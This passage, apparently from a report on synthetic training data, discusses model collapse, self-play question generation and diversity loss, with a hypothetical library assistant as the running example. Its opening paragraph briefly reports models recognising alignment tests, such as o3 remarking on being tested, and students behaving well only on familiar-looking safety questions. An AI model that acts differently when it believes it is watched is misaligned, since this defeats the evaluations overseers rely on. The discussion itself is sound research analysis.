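The corresponding worry about generated safety questions is that the student will behave well only when a message resembles its training questions. Murray and colleagues' results make this plausible, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's uneven behaviour is consistent with it. But Dubiński and colleagues started with harmful answers, and neither they nor Murray and colleagues compared generated safety questions with real ones. Models can also learn to recognise tests without training on artificial safety questions. OpenAI found that the share of samples in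 which o3 remarked on being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that included no alignment scenarios.

The library could check its assistant with fairly little effort. It could set aside some of the generated requests for other patrons' records and have staff retype each one as a hurried patron might, without changing its meaning. If the trained assistant refused the originals more often than the retyped versions, it would have learned to respond partly to the style of the generated requests.

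## Evidence on narrowing over repeated rounds and across models

Most of the training experiments so far had a single round, in which a generator wrote questions and a student learned from them. In practice, developers work in cycles. The library might have this year's assistant write the questions used to train next year's, and those questions might also end up in other developers' training sets.

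People who worry about these cycles often merge three claims: that one model's output is narrow, that different models resemble one another, and that training on generated data makes either problem worse over time. There is plenty of evidence that a single model repeats itself, but it doesn't show whether the other two claims are true. For example, a model could be narrow from the start and stay equally narrow for ten rounds.

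### How a rare question disappears

Suppose the library starts with 1,000 real questions, two of them about braille books. It trains a generator on them, uses it to write 1,000 new questions, discards the old ones and trains the next generator on the new set. Assume every generator perfectly reproduces the share of each topic in its training set.

The chance that the first new set contains no braille question is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If that happens, the next generator learns a share of zero, and no later round can bring the subject back. If the set contains four braille questions, the next generator starts from a share of 0.4%, but a few unlucky rounds can still eliminate the subject. The chance that braille has disappeared is about 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten.

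A larger set nearly removes this risk. With 100,000 questions, 200 of them about braille, the subject would almost never disappear within ten rounds. But real generators also overproduce common outputs, which a larger set doesn't correct. Suppose 90% of patrons word a request one way and 10% another. If each round raises these shares to the power 1.2 and rescales them, a mild version of the γ effect in preference training, the rarer wording's share falls to 0.4% after five rounds.

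Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse, a term that *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2025) credits to Shumailov and colleagues. In 2024, Shumailov's group reported that language models lost the less likely parts of the original distribution when, over repeated rounds, each model was trained on the previous model's text in place of the original.

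Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the damage stays limited if developers keep the real data and add each round's output to it. In the library's case, nine rounds would produce a training set of 10,000 questions. Even if none of the 9,000 generated questions mentioned braille, the two original ones would remain, and there would be an 18% chance of the subject appearing in the next 1,000 questions. Keeping the real questions would therefore allow the subject to recover, but its share of the training set would still have fallen from 0.2% to 0.02%.

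*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also cites Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that collapse can persist unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible, because an error can stop growing and still be larger than it would be with real data alone.

### Several rounds of instruction tuning

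Luo and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the library's situation because the model in training writes only the questions, and an outside model, GPT-5-mini, supplies checked answers. In each round, the researchers added the new question-answer pairs to the original human data and the pairs from earlier rounds, then retrained the same starting model on the full set. The table shows average scores on four reasoning benchmarks after five rounds.

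| Model | Before training | Human data only | Human data and Self-Instruct questions | Human data and targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

None of the five models collapsed, as expected if keeping real data prevents collapse. But adding Self-Instruct questions to the human data slightly lowered the average score of all five, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. The comparison covers only the fifth round, so it is unclear whether the drop grew over the rounds or was there from the start.

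The targeted questions produced better results than human data alone. The model wrote them from a list of skills on which it had made mistakes. A program made unlikely words more probable during generation, then kept the questions on which the model's sampled answers disagreed moderately. Without the list of weak skills, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 43.2, slightly below its score before any training.

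Luo and colleagues think ordinary generated questions help mostly with skills a model already has. After training on accumulated synthetic data, the same Llama model seemed better at problems about money but worse at algebra and scheduling. This breakdown is approximate because a language model tagged the skills. The equivalent for the library would be an assistant that gets better at renewals each year and worse at interlibrary loans, while its average score changes little.

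The same paper includes a run on Wikipedia passages that replaced the text itself. With ordinary high-randomness sampling, the models got worse at predicting real passages after every round. The decline was much clearer than in the instruction-tuning runs, but those runs kept the real data and used an outside model to supply the answers.

Using real questions may not prevent narrowing if the answers come from the model's own earlier rounds. Hu and colleagues tested something similar with pictures. They had an image model draw pictures for 1,000 fixed human captions, trained it on those pictures paired with the original captions, and repeated this for ten rounds. The pictures became less varied. When the researchers instead fixed the pictures and regenerated the captions, the captions became more varied and less fluent, a decline that a developer checking only for lost variety would have missed.

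### One model sets problems for another

Self-play systems replace the questions completely. In R-Zero, a system from 2025, two copies of a base model take turns. One copy sets mathematics problems, and the other answers each problem several times. If s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the setter's reward is

min(s, 1 − s) − (size of the problem's cluster) / (size of the batch)

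The first part is highest when half of the answers agree, which suggests the problem is suitably difficult. The second part penalises problems that share many words with others in the same batch. The solver then trains on problems of medium difficulty, treating the most common answer to each as correct.

The problems lose variety despite the penalty. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a GPT-5.6 model to group 200 problems from R-Zero's fifth round by task and solution method. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample. The penalty had little effect on the largest type because the word-overlap measure had split it into 22 clusters.

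*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. Self-BLEU hardly changed, so a developer relying on it would have missed the narrowing. The problems also became too easy. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average share of solver answers that agreed rose from 0.50 to 0.86.

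Problems also repeat from one round to the next. In Li, He and colleagues' *R-Diverse* (2026), GPT-4o compared new R-Zero problems with their closest matches from earlier rounds. The share it labelled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Some increase would occur even if the model writing the problems stayed the same, because each round adds to the earlier problems that a new one could match. But when the researchers gave the system a memory of past problems and penalised similarity to them, the share fell from 59% to 53%. To compare problems, the system first turned each one into a short program for solving it, so that changing chickens and rabbits to cars and wheels didn't count as new.

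R-Zero's solver also gets worse after a few rounds. In the *R-Diverse* experiments, a 4-billion-parameter solver's mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, close to the untrained model's 42.6. With the memory and the new similarity measure, the score reached 52.6.

Problems with no valid answer are another possible cause of the decline, besides lost variety. In *Questioning the Questions*, the share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The difficulty filter reduced it further, to 27.6%, because solvers often give inconsistent answers to problems that make no sense. Solvers trained on a set of 1,273 problems reached a final score of 46.5, compared with 49.9 for solvers trained on the same set after 507 invalid problems had been repaired.

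Dineen and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of question variety. They took the final problems from several runs, kept those for which GPT-5-mini independently reached the stated answer, and trained a new student model on each set. The student trained on problems from a run designed to preserve variety averaged 41.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for the ordinary run and 30.1 before training. Most of the lead came from two benchmarks. The more varied run also tended to produce more correct problems, so the sets may have differed in size.

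### What keeps the questions varied

Dineen and colleagues preserved variety by blocking a random part of the setter's vocabulary in each batch, which kept it from settling on fixed phrases. Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary raised an 8-billion-parameter solver's average from 39.4 to 43.8 but lowered a smaller solver's from 38.3 to 36.5. The method would be of little use to the library, since patrons use their full vocabulary when they ask questions.

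Comparing questions by type would suit the library better. The system in *Questioning the Questions* compares each new problem with eight others from the same batch and rejects it if any has the same type. If a share p of the batch has that type, the problem's chance of passing is about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. The solver also learns to reject invalid problems from examples labelled by GPT-5.6. After ten rounds, this system's solver scored 5.75 points above the untrained model, while R-Zero's scored 11.57 points below it. To use the check on users' questions, the developer would have to adjust the rejection rate to match the real mix of question types, or it would remove most questions about opening hours.

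*Survive or Collapse* (2026) also emphasises what enters the training set. Self-play stayed stable under every reward the researchers tried when problems had to pass a strict check, and under none of them without it. Such checks are harder to apply to user messages.

Another remedy is to give the setter new material. In Liu, Jin and colleagues' *SPICE* (2025), the setter reads a web document that the solver can't see and writes a question from it. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.9% with the documents and 40.7% without them. The researchers didn't measure the variety of the questions, but an example shows how the questions changed. From a passage about the solar system, the setter first asked for the Moon's diameter. After more training, it used the same passage to ask how far an alien planet would be from its star if its moon produced perfect eclipses. The documents supplied new subjects,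 but rewarding difficulty made the questions less like ones that people ask.

Even with new material and automatic checks, a setter can run short of new questions. *SQL-Zero* (Pedrozo, Dollis and colleagues, 2026) used self-play to train models to turn questions into database queries. The setter wrote a query and a matching question, and a program ran the query to check it. After each round, the researchers removed questions whose queries had the same structure. This normally left 20,000 questions, but only 7,084 in the smaller model's third round.

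The generated questions still compared well with human ones as training data. On the main test, the smaller model scored between 43.7% and 45.3% after self-play and 41.9% after training on 8,390 human-written pairs for the same databases, a difference that was not statistically significant. The larger model kept improving slightly on that test over three rounds, but its score on unfamiliar databases fell from 82.4% to 79.8%, below the 82.2% it scored before training. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar pattern, in which accuracy rose while variety and performance on unfamiliar tasks declined.

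When and how the setter writes problems may also affect how varied they are. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) reports that arithmetic problems written one at a time during training were more varied than 6,400 written beforehand in batches of 16. But the setter kept learning only in the first case, so the batches may not explain the difference.

### Self-play with ordinary requests

Mathematics problems are very different from a patron's questions. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant write general requests and answer them. A reward model scored the answers. The reward for writing requests rose when the answers scored badly, and the rewards for both writing and answering rose when the assistant rated the exchange as high in quality.

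The self-play model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, almost the same as the 40.9% for a model trained on Alpaca's questions. Ties were counted separately, so an unchanged model would win about a third. Alpaca's questions also came from a model, so this result doesn't compare self-play with real users' questions.

When Kuba and colleagues continued from the Alpaca-trained model, self-play raised its overall win rate to 43.1% but lowered its win rate on Koala, a set of requests like those chatbot users write. They suspect that the orderly style of the generated requests caused the drop. After 1,000 steps, one request was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500 steps, another was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

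The reward probably encouraged this style. The quality rating gave a point for an instruction that was "clear, specific, and well-structured". An instruction like "cant renew my book" probably wouldn't earn that point. The experiment used one small model and didn't vary the style separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues, without data, that setters in open-ended subjects will favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare ones.

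Simulated conversations may narrow too. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes research in which models that talked to each other for many turns drifted into similar states whatever the original topic. If a library's simulated patrons did this, longer dialogues could be more alike than short ones.

### Similarity between models

Switching generators wouldn't add much variety to the library if different models wrote alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give similar answers to the same open-ended request. Fortier and colleagues took their 100 requests from that study and also tested base models from three developers. The table shows each base model's most common image in 100 metaphors per topic, when the text began "Sure! Happy to help."

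| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |

All three models preferred a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language. This suggests that tuning data isn't the main cause of similarity between models either. That similarity may also help explain why answers from four models gave Schaffelder and Gatt's students much less variety than human answers did.

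Tuning data can still strengthen a preference. When Fortier and colleagues added a single example of a topic's most common image to the fine-tuning data, the trained model used that image in 48% to 92% of its metaphors. A rare but sensible image added in the same way appeared in only 1% to 12%. If generated training data mostly contains what models already tend to write, it could make them more alike even if it didn't originally cause the similarity.

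The researchers changed the example answers but not the questions, and every request had the form "Write a metaphor about [topic]". The results don't show whether different models write similar library questions, or whether training on such questions makes assistants more alike.

### Generated questions in logs and web text

The advice to keep real data assumes that the developer knows which data is real. Public chat logs can contain model-written messages, for example if a developer tests a chatbot with a script or a user pastes in a prompt that another assistant wrote. Web pages can contain model-written FAQs. A generator trained on this material would learn partly from the output of earlier models.

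The effect on a log depends on how much of it is generated. If a share c of the messages comes from a generator with distribution Q and the rest from real users with distribution P, the distance between the log and P is c times the distance between Q and P. If 20% of the log were generated, the library's earlier distance of 0.55 would fall to 0.11, and the log would still contain the rare needs at four-fifths of their true share.

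Some model-written messages belong in the log, however. If a patron has an assistant write to the library about a fine, the library's own assistant has to answer, so the message is part of real use. The same test question sent by a script every night is not part of real use, but a detector of machine-written text couldn't distinguish it from the patron's message. The detector might also remove messages from people who write formally. Using only older logs would reduce contamination, but their topics would be out of date.

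This route is also slower and less complete than the loops in most collapse experiments. New messages are added to old ones on the web and in public logs, so the process looks more like accumulation than replacement. The library would create a tighter loop if it deleted its original questions and had each new assistant write the next training set.

None of the experiments described here followed deployed assistants over successive releases, so they don't show that generated questions make those assistants similar. Shared web text, similar example answers and preference training could also do so. To isolate the effect of generated questions, a developer would have to train several assistants that differed only in the source of their training questions, then measure whether the ones trained on generated questions gave more similar answers.
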